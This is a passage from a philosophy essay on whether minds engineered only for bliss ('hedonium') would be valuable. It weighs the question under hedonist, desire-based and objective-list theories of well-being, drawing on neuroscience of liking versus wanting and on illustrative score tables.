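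According to Fanciullo, Feldman denies that these are pleasures and asks whether a life made up entirely of unnoticed smells could be a great one. It seems not, which is a difficulty for proposals to fill galaxies with minds that notice nothing. But Fanciullo says such a life might still be somewhat good, and if it is, the total view implies that enough of these lives would make a very good future.

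### What reports of contentless experience can show

Some meditators report states that are closer to a bliss unit than any mood is. *The Complex Brain Hypothesis* (2026) defines "minimal phenomenal experiences" as states in which a person is awake but experiences little or no content. *Functionally Effective Conscious AI Without Suffering* (2020) describes them as a "knowingness" without an object that highly advanced meditators report. If someone in such a state felt pleasure with nothing to be pleased about, Feldman's second step would be false.

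Meditators' reports do not establish that bliss about nothing is pleasure. *Consciousness Self and Language* (2025) notes that meditators value such experiences highly and may describe them afterwards as insight. But people value many experiences for reasons other than pleasure, and a state can be free of suffering without being enjoyable. The reports also often mention birdsong, so at least some of these meditators may have been hearing something, and perhaps enjoying it.

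Timing is another problem, because meditators give their reports after the state has ended, when they again have language and can think about what happened. A meditator who remembers a pleasant state may describe it in the same words as one who is pleased to remember a neutral state. Asking them to rate its pleasantness immediately afterwards would reduce the problem but not remove it.

Brain imaging has not filled the gap. *The Complex Brain Hypothesis* discusses recent studies that found signs of increased entropy, roughly the unpredictability of brain activity, in these meditative states. Unusually rich experiences can also raise entropy, so entropy alone cannot distinguish a full experience from an empty one, let alone a pleasant one from a neutral one. The result also gives a designer some reason for caution, since an experience that seems simple may depend on complex brain activity.

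Clear evidence that meditators reach blissful states with no content would considerably weaken the attitudinal argument. It would not show that a bliss unit can have such states, because a meditator's brain still has the systems for thought and memory even when the meditator is not using them.

### Units pleased about something false or trivial

Suppose a designer gives each unit something to be pleased about. On Feldman's basic theory, the object of a pleasure doesn't affect its value. For critics who think it does, he also constructs variants in which a pleasure's value is its intensity multiplied by a factor that depends on its object. In the truth-adjusted variant, a pleasure counts for less if its object is false. In the desert-adjusted variant, it counts for less if its object does not deserve to give anyone pleasure.

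Suppose the truth factor is 1 for a true object and 0.1 for a false one, and the desert factor is 1 for a worthy object and 0.01 for a trivial one. The looped marriage proposal from the previous section gives a unit the pleasure of being accepted when nobody has accepted it. At an intensity of 100, this pleasure is worth 100 × 0.1 = 10 on the truth-adjusted variant. It is worth the full 100 on the desert-adjusted variant, assuming that being accepted is a worthy thing to be pleased about. Another unit is equally pleased to feel warm. Its pleasure has a true object, so it is worth 100 on the truth-adjusted variant, but if warmth is a trivial object, it is worth only 1 on the desert-adjusted variant.

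A unit could pass both tests by being pleased about a fact that is true and important, such as the eradication of smallpox. It would need a mind able to understand what a disease is, so it would take more resources and be less like a bare bliss unit. But neither variant requires different units to be pleased about different things, so a cosmos of identical minds all delighted about the eradication of smallpox would fully satisfy both.

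Feldman adopts neither variant as his theory of what makes a life good. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks that people who object to false pleasures are judging a life from outside when they should imagine living it. The hedonist already counts any disturbance the falsehood causes the person, and has nothing else to count. A unit can never discover that its proposal was a loop, so on Feldman's own theory the deception does not make its life worse. He suspects that objections to unworthy pleasures reflect the critics' own tastes.

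He does adjust the value of pleasures when he ranks whole worlds, but the adjustment depends on what the *subject* deserves, so pleasures count for more when they go to deserving people. A bliss unit has never done anything good or bad, so the natural choice is to count its pleasure without adjustment. With the illustrative yields, the ranking would change only if the inhabitants of the varied future were deserving enough to multiply the value of their pleasures more than a hundredfold.

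A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews also expresses doubt that the adjusted theories are still hedonism, because they judge a pleasure's worth by standards other than pleasure. Feldman replies that everything these theories count as good is still a pleasure.

### Three designs compared

The table applies these theories to three designs: a unit that has a pleasant feeling but can't represent anything, a unit that has a pleasant feeling and is pleased to have it, and a unit that enjoys a simulated proposal. The scores are for one unit and use the invented factors above. They assume that every feeling has a strength of 100, every attitude has an intensity of 100, and units with attitudes are complex enough to have them.

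Adding an attitude protects the designer against the possibility that feeling alone is not pleasure, but it uses resources. Suppose it doubles the resources each unit needs, so that resources enough for 100 units of feeling alone produce only 50 with the attitude. Those 50 are pleasure in either case, while the 100 are pleasure only if feeling is enough. A hedonist whose credence that feeling is enough is p expects 100p units of pleasure from the simpler design, and so should prefer it only if p is above 0.5.

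| Theory of pleasure | Pure feeling | Feeling, and being pleased to have it | Pleasure in a simulated proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinctive feeling | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Pleasantness as a quality of other experiences | 0 if the unit has no other experience, otherwise 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Attitudinal | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Attitudinal, adjusted for truth | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| Attitudinal, adjusted for what the object deserves | 0 | 1 if the feeling is a trivial object | 100 |

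## What desire theories say about bliss without wanting

A desire theorist has to ask what a bliss unit wants. People usually want what they enjoy, but experiments on rats and people suggest that brains produce pleasure and motivation in partly separate ways. A designer might therefore be able to build a unit that feels bliss without wanting it.

### How liking and wanting come apart

In the 1980s most neuroscientists believed that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, caused the pleasure of food, drugs and sex. Kent Berridge believed it too, until his own experiments gave evidence against it. He measured pleasure by facial reactions. Sweet tastes make newborn babies lick their lips and bitter tastes make them gape, and apes, monkeys and rats react similarly.

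Experiments on rats suggest that dopamine does not cause pleasure. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in two main reward areas after injections of a toxin. These rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward on their own, but they licked normally, which is taken as a sign of pleasure, when the experimenters put a sweet solution in their mouths. They could also learn to dislike a sweet taste, and then gaped at it, so the licking was more than a fixed reflex.

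Berridge (2018) reports in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* that electrically stimulating the dopamine system made rats intensely eager to eat but did not increase their reactions to sweetness. Later studies found the same split in people's own ratings. Suppressing dopamine reduced how much people wanted food, cocaine or heroin, but not how much they liked it. L-dopa, a medication that produces surges of dopamine, did not raise ratings of pleasure.

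Some small brain regions, called hedonic hotspots, do affect the licking. Peciña and Berridge injected an opioid drug at many points in one part of the nucleus accumbens, a reward area. According to *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger*, reactions to sugar tripled only when the drug was injected into one quadrant, but the rats ate two to eight times as much as usual wherever it was injected.

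Murata and Berridge (2026), in *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, found another hotspot in a reward area that receives signals about smell. They injected three drugs there in 13 rats, on different days, and followed each with weak sugar water. The drugs raised the number of positive reactions to between 173 and 198 per cent of the level after a neutral injection. In 12 other rats, injecting the opioid among these drugs further to the side cut the number to 61 per cent. None of the drugs produced a positive reaction before the rats received the sugar water. The hotspot therefore seems to amplify the pleasure of a taste without creating pleasure by itself. This gives some support to the idea that pleasantness must belong to another experience, but the support is weak because a rat might feel good without licking.

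The best-known human cases are harder to interpret. Around 1970, the psychiatrist Robert Heath put electrodes in the brain of a man known as patient B-19 to try to cure him of depression and homosexuality. B-19 could stimulate himself by pressing a button, and did so some 1,500 times in one three-hour session. Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain* quotes Heath's report that this gave him "feelings of pleasure, alertness, and warmth". In the BBC's *The science of addiction*, Berridge instead describes the effect as intense sexual arousal. Berridge and Kringelbach (2015), in *Pleasure systems in the brain*, doubt that the classic "pleasure electrodes" caused pleasure at all. The forum post *The Neuroscience of Pleasure* interprets the transcripts of such cases as mostly showing wanting, sometimes with an unpleasant nervousness, but allows that a few patients did like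 the stimulation. The number of button presses cannot settle the question, since a patient might press because it feels good or because they feel driven to.

Recent work mostly supports a partial separation between wanting and liking. *The Endogenous Opioid System in Compulsive Eating*, a review from July 2026, describes overlapping but distinct circuits that let motivation rise without more pleasure. A brain-imaging study from May 2026, *What a stimulus predicts, not what it depicts, determines striatal reward signals*, found that activity in one region before any juice arrived distinguished the offers people would accept from those they would decline. A different region responded most to the juice itself. The researchers did not ask participants how much they enjoyed the juice, so the link to liking is an inference.

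*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, published in 2025, defends a theory by Rolls that ties pleasure and wanting more closely together. On this theory, genes specify certain rewards as goals, which explains both why an animal works for a reward and what it feels when it gets one. This link makes sense for evolved animals, because one that enjoyed food but never looked for it would starve. But the designer of a bliss unit can supply the reward directly, so even if Rolls is right about evolved brains, an artificial mind might feel pleasure without pursuing it.

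### What a licking rat can show about feeling

Berridge writes "liking" in quotation marks when he means the reaction and the brain process behind it, which can occur with or without a conscious feeling. For example, unnoticed smiling faces made a drink more appealing to people but did not change how they rated their own mood. A rat could likewise lick without feeling pleasure.

The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux thinks science cannot determine whether animals feel anything when they react. Berridge answers that we also lack proof of what other people feel, and that demanding certainty only for animals is a double standard. He adds that the rat experiments separated liking from wanting about ten years before human ratings began to confirm the split. The agreement between the two is good evidence that the rats' licking is related to whatever people report when they say they like something, though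 it does not show that rats are conscious.

A designer who copied the hotspots and maximized the reaction might therefore produce "liking" that nobody feels. The human ratings are more relevant to hedonium because they concern felt pleasure. They show that pleasure can stay constant while some wanting declines, which suggests that it does not rise and fall with the motivation to get more. But the people in these studies still had desires, so their ratings don't show that a bliss unit with no desires could feel pleasure.

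### Which desires count

Desire theories appeal to many philosophers because they tie a person's good to what that person cares about. Peter Railton holds that whatever is good for someone must be something they would find at least somewhat attractive if they were rational and aware. A pleasant state might fail this test if the person in it were wholly indifferent to it.

The simplest desire theory counts actual desires. If a subject has satisfied desires of strengths s₁ to sⱼ and frustrated desires of strengths f₁ to fₖ, its well-being is

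(s₁ + … + sⱼ) − (f₁ + … + fₖ).

A bliss unit with no desires has none satisfied and none frustrated, so its well-being is 0 however pleasant its state, and adding more units keeps the total at 0. If, for illustration, the inhabitants of the varied future want each of their five goods with a strength of 1, the varied future scores 5 and the uniform future 0. Pain raises the same difficulty as it did for Feldman, since a unit in agony scores 0 if it has no desire for the agony to stop.

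Idealized desire theories deal with misinformed desires. Someone who doesn't know they are allergic to cherries may want a slice of cherry pie that would do them no good. On these theories, something benefits a person only if a fully informed version of that person would advise them to want it. It is unclear what this implies for a bliss unit, because an informed version would need beliefs and the ability to compare options, which the designer left out of the unit. We can imagine a larger mind that remembers being the unit and recommends the bliss, but its advice would depend on desires that the unit never had. A theorist who accepts that advice can give the unit a positive score, but only by letting a different mind decide what is good for it.

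Parfit also distinguished global desires, which are about a whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. Wanting to be a good parent is a global desire, and wanting a coffee is not. If only global desires count, a unit with no conception of its own life scores 0 even if it wants many things from moment to moment.

### Pleasure as a feeling that one wants

The verdict of 0 assumes that a state can be pleasant even if its subject does not want it. Chris Heathwood denies this. He holds that a sensation is pleasant because its subject wants it for its own sake while having it. The warmth of a hot bath, for example, is a pleasure because the bather wants that warmth while feeling it. Like Feldman's theory, Heathwood's does not require all pleasures to share a feeling.

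If Heathwood is right, bliss without wanting is impossible. A unit with a feeling but no desire for it has no pleasure, so hedonists and desire theorists should both score it 0. A unit that wants the feeling it has gets both a pleasure and a satisfied desire. In the illustrative numbers, the uniform future scores 100 again. The varied future still scores 5, where a hedonist would give it 1, because its inhabitants also want knowledge, achievement, friendship and autonomy. They would have to want each good 20 times as strongly for their future to match the uniform one. Heathwood's view therefore moves the desire theorist most of the way back to the hedonist's ranking. It also removes the problem about agony, since a pain is presumably a sensation that its subject wants not to have.

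Critics can object that Heathwood has the order backwards, and that we want the warmth because it is pleasant. People also seem to want some sensations that they don't enjoy. Someone curious about what an electric shock feels like might want the feeling for itself while finding it unpleasant. Heathwood can reply that the person wants the knowledge and only puts up with the shock, or that the curiosity competes with a stronger desire for the shock to end. The second reply is less convincing for a mild, neutral sensation such as numbness, which someone could want to feel out of curiosity without enjoying it.

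Timothy Schroeder connects pleasure and desire in another way. As Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini explain, he thinks that pleasure represents an increase in the overall satisfaction of one's desires, much as a fuel gauge represents the level in a tank. Like a gauge, this representation can be wrong, so a designer could build a unit that constantly represented its desires as better satisfied than before, although nothing it wanted had happened. On Schroeder's theory the unit would feel pleasure, but a desire theorist would still have no reason to think it was better off.

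### Whether "wanting" is the same as desire

Rats without dopamine seem to enjoy sugar that they do not want. They are a counterexample to Heathwood's theory only if the "wanting" that Berridge measures is what philosophers mean by desire.

Berridge uses "wanting" for incentive salience, the pull that a reward or a sign of it exerts, often in short bursts. He distinguishes it from cognitive wanting, which aims at a goal and draws on memories and expectations. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* identifies cognitive wanting with the ordinary state we express by saying "I desire that…". The two normally go together, but an experiment separated them. Rats learned that the appearance of a lever meant a mouthful of water as salty as the Dead Sea, and they shrank from it. The experimenters then used drugs to make the rats short of salt for the first time in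 their lives. When the lever next appeared, the rats jumped on it and nibbled it before they had tasted the salt again. They remembered the salt only as disgusting, so a desire based on those memories would have kept them away.

A second example comes from a study of cocaine users that Robinson and Berridge discuss. The users could press one button for a dose of cocaine too small to feel and another for salt water. They pressed the cocaine button more often, but insisted that both gave placebos and that they had tried them equally. Robert Stalnaker defines a desire as a disposition to act in ways that would bring about its object if one's beliefs were true. These users believed that neither button delivered cocaine, so a desire for cocaine in Stalnaker's sense does not explain their choice.

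Desire in Heathwood's sense also differs from incentive salience. It is directed at a sensation the subject already has, and having the desire requires no effort. The rats had lost the motivation to go and get food, but they may still have wanted the sweetness while it was in their mouths. Licking usually goes along with swallowing, so it could express that preference. But the licking would then be evidence both for the pleasure and for the desire that is supposed to make the sensation a pleasure. A fairer test would use people with low dopamine who still rate milkshakes as highly as anyone else, such as some patients with Parkinson's disease. If they called the taste delicious but sincerely did not care whether it continued, Heathwood's theory would face a serious problem.

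Heathwood can also say that incentive salience is often the wrong kind of wanting. Warren Quinn imagines a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees is off, though he sees no appeal in doing so. Heathwood thinks that satisfying this disposition does the man no good, and that a desire counts only if the person is "genuinely attracted" to its object. Someone with an addiction who craves a drug they no longer enjoy may be in a similar position. But Heathwood must then explain what genuine attraction is. If it means finding something pleasant, his explanation of pleasure is circular.

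### Units built to want their bliss

A designer could give each unit a desire for the feeling it has. On the theory that adds up actual desires, that feeling would then be good for the unit whether or not Heathwood is right about pleasure. More oddly, a unit that wanted only for 2 + 2 to equal 4 would also do well on this theory, even if it felt nothing pleasant, because its desire could never be frustrated. If such units took fewer resources than blissful ones, a desire theorist of this kind should prefer them to hedonium.

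Parfit's addiction case in *Reasons and Persons* tests that way of counting. Someone offers to inject you with a drug that will make you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. You will have an ample supply, so you can satisfy the desire at once. Neither the injection nor the promptly satisfied desire is pleasant or painful. If each morning's desire has a strength of 10, then 10,000 mornings add up to 100,000, which could exceed the total for everything else you ever want. Yet most people would turn the offer down and not think they had missed anything. Parfit concludes that if desires determine how well a life goes, global desires, which are about one's life as a whole, should take precedence, and most of us would prefer a life without the addiction.

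Unlike the addict's satisfaction, a bliss unit's is pleasant. A strict desire theorist cannot appeal to this difference, because on that theory pleasure counts only if the subject wants it. More importantly, you turn down the injections because of preferences you already have, while a bliss unit has no preferences before the designer creates it. Parfit's case therefore shows that adding desires to an existing life need not improve it, but leaves open whether it is good to create a new subject whose only desire is satisfied.

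Christoph Fehige argues that creating a satisfied desire does a person no good. In his example, we paint the tree nearest the Sydney Opera House red and give Kate a pill that makes her want that tree to be red. Kate now has a satisfied desire, but we don't seem to have done her any favour. Fehige's view, antifrustrationism, is that a satisfied desire is no better than no desire, and a frustrated one is worse than either. Ajantaival (2024) counts it among the "minimalist" theories, which recognize no independent goods and measure how well a life goes by the absence of bad things.

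The next table compares the rules, assuming that the inhabitants of the varied future have one frustrated desire of strength 1 in addition to their five satisfied desires, and that their only global desire is for autonomy. The numbers are illustrative.

| Desires that count | Uniform future, units want nothing | Uniform future, units want their bliss | Varied future |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, satisfied minus frustrated | 0 | 100 | 4 |
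| Global desires only | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Frustrated desires only, as losses | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Antifrustrationism implies that hedonium is not worth building, but it ranks the varied future worst, below an empty universe and both kinds of hedonium, which it ranks equally. It also implies that a splendid life with a single disappointment is worse for the person than a life with no desires at all. Many people will take these implications as reasons to reject the view. Ajantaival replies that opposing views also have implications that are hard to accept. If goods can always make up for harms, a life with long periods of unbearable agony can be better than a completely untroubled one, provided it contains enough pleasure.

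A designer could also try to pass Parfit's test by giving each unit a global desire, for example that its whole existence be blissful. The unit would then need some conception of its existence as a whole, and so a larger mind. The theory that counts only global desires would count such a desire even if an engineer created it. Human desires come from genes and upbringing, which people don't choose either, so a theorist who wants to exclude engineered desires has to explain what makes their origin worse.

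Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that a genuine attraction comes from the desire system working normally, whereas an addictive drug takes over that system. They propose that an artificial agent's disposition to act would be a genuine attraction if it came from reasoning about how to achieve the agent's basic goals. This criterion would exclude a simple bliss unit, which does not reason, but not every mind whose goals came from a designer.

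### Satisfied desires without pleasure

*AI Wellbeing* is mainly about the converse of a bliss unit, an artificial agent that may get what it wants without feeling anything. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini focus on language agents, which combine a language model with stored records of observations, goals and plans. In 2023, Park and colleagues built a simulated town called Smallville, where one such agent had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and revised its plans accordingly.

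On Stalnaker's account, the agent wanted to hold the party because it was disposed to act in ways that would bring the party about. Theories that identify desires with internal representations also imply this, since the goal was written in the agent's memory and influenced what it did. If the agent had no conscious experience, a successful party would have satisfied its desire without giving it any felt pleasure. A desire theorist could count this as a benefit to the agent, but a hedonist who thinks pleasure must be felt could not.

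Feldman imagines a man, Stoicus, who wants peace and quiet, gets it, and dies content without ever having felt sensory pleasure. Most people would agree that his life went well for him. But Stoicus is conscious and enjoys his quiet, in the sense of being pleased about it, so his case gives little support to the idea that a system with no experiences can have well-being. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think such well-being is possible, though they do not claim to have proved that any AI system has it.

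Someone who finds it absurd that an unfeeling program could benefit from a party can add a condition to the desire theory that only conscious subjects have well-being. A system would then need both consciousness and a satisfied desire to score above 0. The bliss unit still wouldn't score above 0, because it has experience but no satisfied desire.

The purpose of a unit of hedonium belongs to its designer, so it is a mistake to conclude, as people sometimes do, that the unit must be satisfied because it gets exactly what it was made for. By contrast, the party was the Smallville agent's own goal, at least on these theories, because the agent kept a record of it and acted on it. A bliss unit does neither. If its bliss began to fade, the designer might try to repair the unit, but the unit would do nothing to preserve its bliss. Suppose a designer's desire for a universe full of bliss has a strength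 of 100. Fulfilling that desire adds 100 to the designer's own well-being once, whether the universe contains a thousand units or a trillion, and a desire theorist must weigh that against what everyone else wants.

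## What objective-list theories say about bliss without achievement, knowledge or friendship

An objective-list theory that includes pleasure can count a bliss unit's pleasure as good for it even if the unit wants nothing. Rice (2013), in *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well-Being*, lists loving relationships, meaningful knowledge, autonomy, achievement and pleasure as goods, and does not look for an underlying feature that makes them all good. Hooker, in *The Elements of Well-Being*, defends nearly the same five, which are also the goods in the varied future.

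### What a bliss unit has and lacks

Hooker tests whether something belongs on the list by imagining two lives that are as alike as possible, except that one contains more of it. It belongs if that life is better for the person and no other difference explains why. Pleasure passes this test because extra pleasure would make a life a little better even if it came from a false belief, an insignificant success or a bodily urge. A bliss unit's pleasure should pass too, if bliss about nothing counts as pleasure.

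Hooker follows Thomas Hurka in valuing knowledge that explains a great deal, such as the basic truths of physics, more than knowledge of a middling player's batting average 33 years ago. Hooker values knowledge of one's own failings and other important facts about oneself even more. A bliss unit has no beliefs and so knows nothing. A designer could add the belief "this feels good", but the unit would then know only one narrow fact, which explains nothing else.

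Gwen Bradford defines an achievement as a difficult process that competently causes its product. Hurka adds that long and complex achievements are worth more than narrow and easy ones. A bliss unit attempts nothing, so it achieves nothing. Converting a galaxy into hedonium would be a considerable achievement, but it would belong to whoever did the converting, not to the units.

Friendship requires at least two beings who care about each other, so a trillion units that merely exist side by side have no friends. Hooker considers whether friendship is only a kind of achievement, since it can take decades of patience with a moody and self-destructive friend. He thinks it isn't, because someone with many achievements and no friends would gain far more from a first friendship than from one more achievement.

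Philosophers disagree most about autonomy. Hooker assumes that a life is autonomous to the extent that the person has a variety of important options, chooses according to their own value judgements, and has thought about those judgements at least once. If Jack controls what Jill values, she lacks autonomy even when she acts on her values. A bliss unit has no options or values. If its designer gave it values, it would still lack autonomy, as Jill does, unless it could also reflect on them.

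Hurka, a perfectionist, values knowledge and achievement as exercises of the human capacity to reason about what is true and what to do. But perfectionism can also apply to other beings. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote Dale Dorsey's remark that the best life for a cat consists in developing and exercising whatever makes it a cat. By the same reasoning, the best life for a bliss unit might consist in feeling bliss, which it does perfectly.

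A perfectionist can answer that the unit exercises its one capacity but never develops it. Voyager, an AI agent that plays Minecraft and adds each new skill to a library, fits Dorsey's description better, though it may feel nothing. The perfectionist can also say that a unit's nature is poorer than a cat's or a person's. This is plausible, but it requires a standard for ranking natures, which the idea of perfecting one's own nature does not provide.

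### Whether the lists are arbitrary

Philosophers' lists differ. John Finnis, a philosopher of law, lists life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness and religion. He leaves out pleasure, so a bliss unit has none of the goods on his list unless it counts as alive. In *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being* (2013), Fletcher proposes achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue. He thinks each of these requires the subject to have a favourable attitude. On this view, a unit with a feeling but no attitudes would lack even pleasure, though a designer could fix this by making the unit like its feeling.

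This variety can make objective lists seem arbitrary. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini ask why a list should contain these goods and not others, and how much each contributes to well-being. Desire theorists answer both questions by saying that something is good for a person because, and to the extent that, the person wants it.

Fletcher replies that every theory of well-being must leave something unexplained. Hedonists have no informative account of why pleasure is good for us, and desire theorists have none for why it is good for us to get what we want. He compares a list to the Ten Commandments, which name wrong acts without explaining what makes them wrong. A list can be correct even if nobody has found the explanation. We can also test a list by imagining two identical lives and adding a supposed good to one of them. If the addition makes no difference to how well that life goes, we have some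 evidence against listing that good. Knowledge might be left off for a different reason, because the cases where it seems good for someone may be cases of achievement, and listing both would count the same thing twice.

The reply explains well why these goods belong on the list, but not how much each contributes. Fletcher leaves the relative importance of his six items open. In judging hedonium, their relative importance matters far more than which items are listed. Fletcher's list omits knowledge and autonomy, so in the illustrative numbers the varied future would keep only its pleasure, achievement and friendship. Its total would fall from 5 to 3, which makes little difference in a comparison with 100.

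### Adding, capping and multiplying

The table combines the illustrative yields by three rules. The first adds the five goods, the second adds them but ignores any pleasure above 1 unit, and the third multiplies them.

| Rule | Uniform future | Varied future | Uniform as a share of varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 100 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 100 | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 5 | 20 |
| Add, with pleasure capped at 1 | 1 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 5 | 0.2 |
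| Multiply | 100 × 0 × 0 × 0 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 |

An objective-list theorist who adds up the goods should prefer the uniform future, just as a hedonist does. Giving more weight to goods other than pleasure could change this. If each unit of knowledge, achievement, friendship or autonomy counts as much as w units of pleasure, the varied future scores 1 + 4w, which exceeds 100 only if w is above 24.75. Someone may well believe that friendship matters that much more than pleasure, but they have to argue for it. The required weight also rises with the efficiency of hedonium. If designers could get 10,000 units of pleasure from the same resources, w would have to be about 2,500.

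Hedonium's lack of knowledge, achievement, friendship and autonomy is not enough to make it nearly worthless, although people often make this inference. These four of the five goods are missing under every rule in the table, yet the uniform future's score ranges from zero to 20 times that of the varied future, depending on the rule. Even under the cap, it has a fifth of the varied future's value, which is a large loss but not near-worthlessness. Moorhouse and MacAskill write only that an objective-list theorist "might" judge their happiness machines so harshly.

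Our pity for a bliss unit does not show how its life compares with ours. Hooker observes that we feel sorry for people who lack friendship or knowledge, and he takes this as evidence that we think these things are good for them. But his observation covers only people who have no compensating abundance of another good, and a bliss unit may have such an abundance of pleasure.

### Diminishing returns and caps on pleasure

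Hurka has long objected to letting one good make up for all the others. Hurka (2019) points out in *On ‘Hybrid’ Theories of Personal Good* that if a theory simply adds up pleasure and other goods, a life of mindless pleasure could be ideal if the pleasure was intense enough. A "balancing" theory makes this less likely by giving more weight to whichever good a life has less of. On such a theory, if a life has a great deal of pleasure and very little knowledge, a small amount of knowledge improves it more than a large amount of further pleasure.

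Hooker likewise thinks that every good has diminishing returns. A first significant achievement adds more to a life than an equal achievement that follows many others. This is plausible for pleasure too, but diminishing returns alone may not be enough to rank hedonium below a more varied future. Suppose each good contributes the square root of its amount. The uniform future then scores √100 = 10 and the varied future still scores 5. If an amount x instead contributes x raised to the power a, the uniform future scores higher whenever a is above about 0.35. Hurka admits that even on a balancing theory, a life with an immense amount of pleasure and nothing else could in principle be ideal.

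A cap removes that possibility, but it makes some very large differences almost irrelevant. Pummer (2017), in *Lopsided Lives*, illustrates this with a cap on goods other than pleasure. Suppose their contribution to a life approaches 1,000 but never reaches it. Increasing them from 5 units to 200 might raise their contribution from 300 to 999, while increasing them from 500 units to 20 million raises it only from 999.99 to 999.999. Pummer finds it implausible that a difference of 195 units matters a great deal and one of almost 20 million hardly at all. A cap on pleasure has the same effect. Someone who finds endless bliss monotonous may not mind, but the cap also limits how much additional pleasure can improve the life of a person with friends and projects.

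To avoid this, the theorist could lift the cap for any life that contains enough of the other goods. But two lives on either side of that threshold might differ by only one trivial piece of knowledge, and the same huge increase in pleasure could then leave them with enormously different levels of well-being. Pummer calls this hypersensitivity. Making the threshold vague may not help, because on a leading theory of vagueness a sharp boundary still exists and only its location is indeterminate. A designer could also give every unit just enough knowledge and friendship to meet the threshold. Pummer takes such difficulties as evidence for hedonism, which avoids them by having only one good, but he acknowledges that similar reasoning about other goods might favour desire theory instead.

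A cap on each life also does less against hedonium than the table implies. Suppose the uniform future consists of 100 minds with 1 unit of pleasure each. None exceeds the cap, so each scores 1, and on the total view the future scores 100. The table's score of 1 is correct only if a single mind has all the pleasure or the cap applies to the whole future. A cap on the whole future is a claim in axiology, not part of a theory of well-being. It holds that happy lives stop making an outcome better once the outcome contains enough happiness, and it needs a separate defence.

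How we count minds then matters. Bostrom's AI might let many minds share most of their machinery. If 100 blissful processes share so much that they count as one subject, the cap reduces their total from 100 to 1, although the experiences may be the same. Pummer thinks such limits face a further problem about how we divide experience into lives.

### Multiplication, infants and animals

Multiplication avoids that difficulty, since any number of zeros still adds up to zero. Its appeal comes from complementarity, the idea that goods are worth more together. Understanding that one enjoys seems better than the same understanding in one person and an equal enjoyment in another. G. E. Moore's principle of organic unities allows for this, because it says that a whole can have a different value from the sum of its parts. (Moorhouse and MacAskill also use a product, but for the factors that make a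 whole future valuable.)

Multiplying the goods together is a much stronger assumption than complementarity requires. A newborn baby may enjoy milk and warmth, but it has achieved nothing and makes no autonomous choices. If its pleasure is 10 in the illustrative units, its well-being is 10 × 0 = 0, so comforting it does it no good. If it is in pain and its pleasure is −10, its well-being is still 0, so hurting it does it no harm. The same is true of a hen or a mouse. These conclusions are much harder to believe than the claim that hedonium has value, and they are a strong reason to reject a simple product of all five goods.

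Negative numbers cause another problem. If someone is in pain and has enemies instead of friends, and both facts are scored as negative numbers, multiplying them can give a positive result. A theorist could subtract pain separately and multiply only the goods. This would explain why hurting a baby is bad, but not why making one laugh is good.

The theorist could instead count only the goods a creature is capable of having. A mouse would no longer lose points for lacking autonomy, but a bliss unit is capable only of pleasure, so its score would return to 100. Measuring babies by the goods they will have as adults would distinguish them from bliss units, but it gives the wrong answer for a baby who is about to die and doesn't solve the problem for the mouse.

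A better formula counts pleasure even when the other goods are absent, and lets those goods amplify it. One such formula adds 1 to each good, multiplies the results and subtracts 1. The baby with 10 units of pleasure now scores 11 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 − 1 = 10. The varied future scores 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 − 1 = 31, well above the 5 it gets by addition. But the uniform future scores 101 − 1 = 100, so hedonium again ranks first. Other formulas with stronger amplification would rank the varied future first. Plain multiplication counted against hedonium mostly because a zero for any good makes the whole product zero, which also made the baby's pleasure worthless.

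### Pleasure in something worthwhile

On hybrid theories, a pleasure's value depends on what the pleasure is about. Parfit suggested that knowledge, rational activity, mutual love and the awareness of beauty are good for us only when we also strongly want them, and that "[p]leasure with many other kinds of object has no value". Shelly Kagan's similar proposal, quoted in Woodard's *Hybrid Theories*, is that a person is well off if and only if their life contains objective goods and they take pleasure in those goods.

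Hybrid theories require pleasure in the good itself, so having knowledge and pleasure side by side is not enough. Hurka points out that someone who eats chocolate while reading a poem they don't care for has both a pleasure and a worthwhile activity, but lacks the combination hybrid theorists value, because the pleasure isn't in the poem. Kagan also wants the good to be properly connected to the pleasure, perhaps by causing it. To satisfy a hybrid theory, a designer would therefore have to make each bliss unit understand something and enjoy understanding it, rather than just store an encyclopedia in it.

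Hurka calls a hybrid theory radical if neither part has any value without the other, and moderate if each has some value on its own. A radical theory gives the uniform future 0. It gives the varied future 1 if its inhabitants take all their pleasure in their knowledge, friendships and other goods. This improves on multiplying all the goods together, because pleasure in a single worthwhile object is enough. A dog that enjoys its owner's company could do well if companionship counts as an objective good, but a baby's delight in being warm would still be worth nothing.

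Joseph Raz thinks well-being consists in successfully pursuing worthwhile goals. He holds that lying in the sun may be pleasant for someone with no particular interest in beaches, but that it makes no difference to how well their life goes. Hooker objects with the case of Ajay, who has had some success in worthwhile goals and is then introduced to a drink that he savours every night before bed. Ajay's well-being seems to have increased a little. Woodard notes that a hybrid theorist can simply reject this intuition, much as a hedonist rejects the intuition that achievement is good without enjoyment. That reply is consistent, but it makes the hybrid theory less appealing, because the theory's main attraction is that it respects intuitions on both sides.

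A moderate hybrid can give Ajay's drink a little value, and the comparison then depends on how little. Sarch (2012), in *Multi‐Component Theories of Well‐being and Their Structure*, argues that the mathematically simplest theory of this general type fails, and examines more sophisticated ones. As an illustration, suppose that well-being is

P × (d + K + A + F + U),

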